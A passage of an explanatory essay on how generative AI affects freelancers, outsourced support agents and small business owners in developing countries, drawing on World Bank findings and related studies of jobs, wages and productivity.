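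Betai and Chen find no effect on platform workers in developed countries. In the 84-economy study, by contrast, the clear effect was in high-income countries. The two results are consistent if the effect depends on where the person paying for the work is. Employers in rich countries have adopted AI fastest, and they now post fewer job adverts at home and hire fewer freelancers abroad. A country that uses little AI itself can therefore still lose jobs to AI, and measures based on local conditions, such as the Atlas, will miss those losses.

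Low pay does little to protect these freelancers from being replaced by AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) studies firms' spending and finds that those that had spent more of their budgets on online labour marketplaces were more likely to replace labour with AI. The most exposed firms spent about 3 cents on AI for every dollar they stopped spending on labour. A freelancer who did the same work for a tenth of her old fee would still cost about three times as much as the AI. This comparison probably leaves out the time the firm's staff spend giving instructions and checking results, and counting that time would favour the freelancer somewhat.

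AI can assist and replace the same person at once. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (November 2026) looks at Bangladeshi freelancers who use generative AI while it reduces demand for what they sell. It cites research on a leading platform where adverts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. AI may help a freelancer write faster, but she may still have to lower her prices if clients don't want more articles.

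Freelancing platforms are only one part of the trade in services. They handle small, separate tasks that a client can stop buying overnight. A bank that runs its customer service from Manila, by contrast, has contracts, trained staff and legal duties. The World Bank notes that some studies of offshoring more broadly find gains for developing countries, some find losses and others find no measurable effect. The difference matters most for countries that specialise in this work. Betai and Chen estimate that outsourcing employs 1.3 million people in the Philippines and more than 4 million in India. Their data also end in 2024, before AI agents could take on the longer projects that clients were still buying.

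### Support agents and Kenyan business owners

The best-known evidence of AI assisting workers comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied support agents who used a chatbot that suggested replies. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* summarises the result as a 15 percent average rise in the agents' output, with the largest gains among the least experienced. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines for an American software company. The study is therefore evidence about workers in a middle-income country, although a rich-country firm chose and paid for the tool.

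As in the invoicing example, higher output per worker does not necessarily protect jobs. If each agent answers 15 percent more questions, a company that receives the same number of questions as before needs about 13 percent fewer agents (1 / 1.15 = 0.87). Better support might attract customers and bring in more questions, but people rarely contact a help desk more often just because it has become cheaper to run. With some improvement, the chatbot that suggests replies to an agent can send them itself.

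Results were less even in the Kenyan trial of AI advice for business owners. The stronger owners gained, but the weaker ones did worse with the assistant than without it. The World Bank explains that weaker owners tended to follow generic advice even when it didn't suit their business, while stronger owners kept asking questions until they got advice that suited theirs. An average across all owners would hide this, since one half's gains could offset the other half's losses.

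AI narrowed the gap among support agents but widened it among business owners. A likely reason is that support agents deal with one question at a time and learn within minutes whether the answer worked, while business owners have to choose among many possible changes and may wait months to find out whether they chose well. Many self-employed people in poor countries are in the same position as these owners and have no manager or training programme to correct a bad choice, so AI can reduce their income even when it replaces no labour.

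In the World Bank's 2026 survey, firms in both the United States and the six developing countries expected on average to employ about 6 to 7 percent more people in three years because of AI. These are forecasts, and a firm that takes customers from competitors may add staff even as its industry loses jobs.

### Exposed sectors grew, but mostly before generative AI

In low- and middle-income countries, the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment between 2012 and 2023, while the share of the least exposed sectors fell. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs in poorer countries, because at most about a year of the data comes from after ChatGPT's release, and some countries' latest surveys predate it.

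A simpler explanation is structural transformation, in which people move from farming into services that happen to be exposed to AI. This shift would have appeared in the figures even without chatbots. Employment growth in these sectors still provides a rough baseline for later comparisons. If exposed sectors stop gaining employment after 2023 in countries where incomes keep rising, AI would be one possible cause.

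These sectors contribute more to economic growth than to employment. The World Bank finds that computing, finance and professional services provided 2 percent of Kenya's jobs but 19 percent of its growth between 2006 and 2019. It is also concerned about Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which have tried to become regional centres for service exports. In parts of that region, unemployment is concentrated among educated young people, the same group for whom entry-level job adverts are disappearing in India and China.
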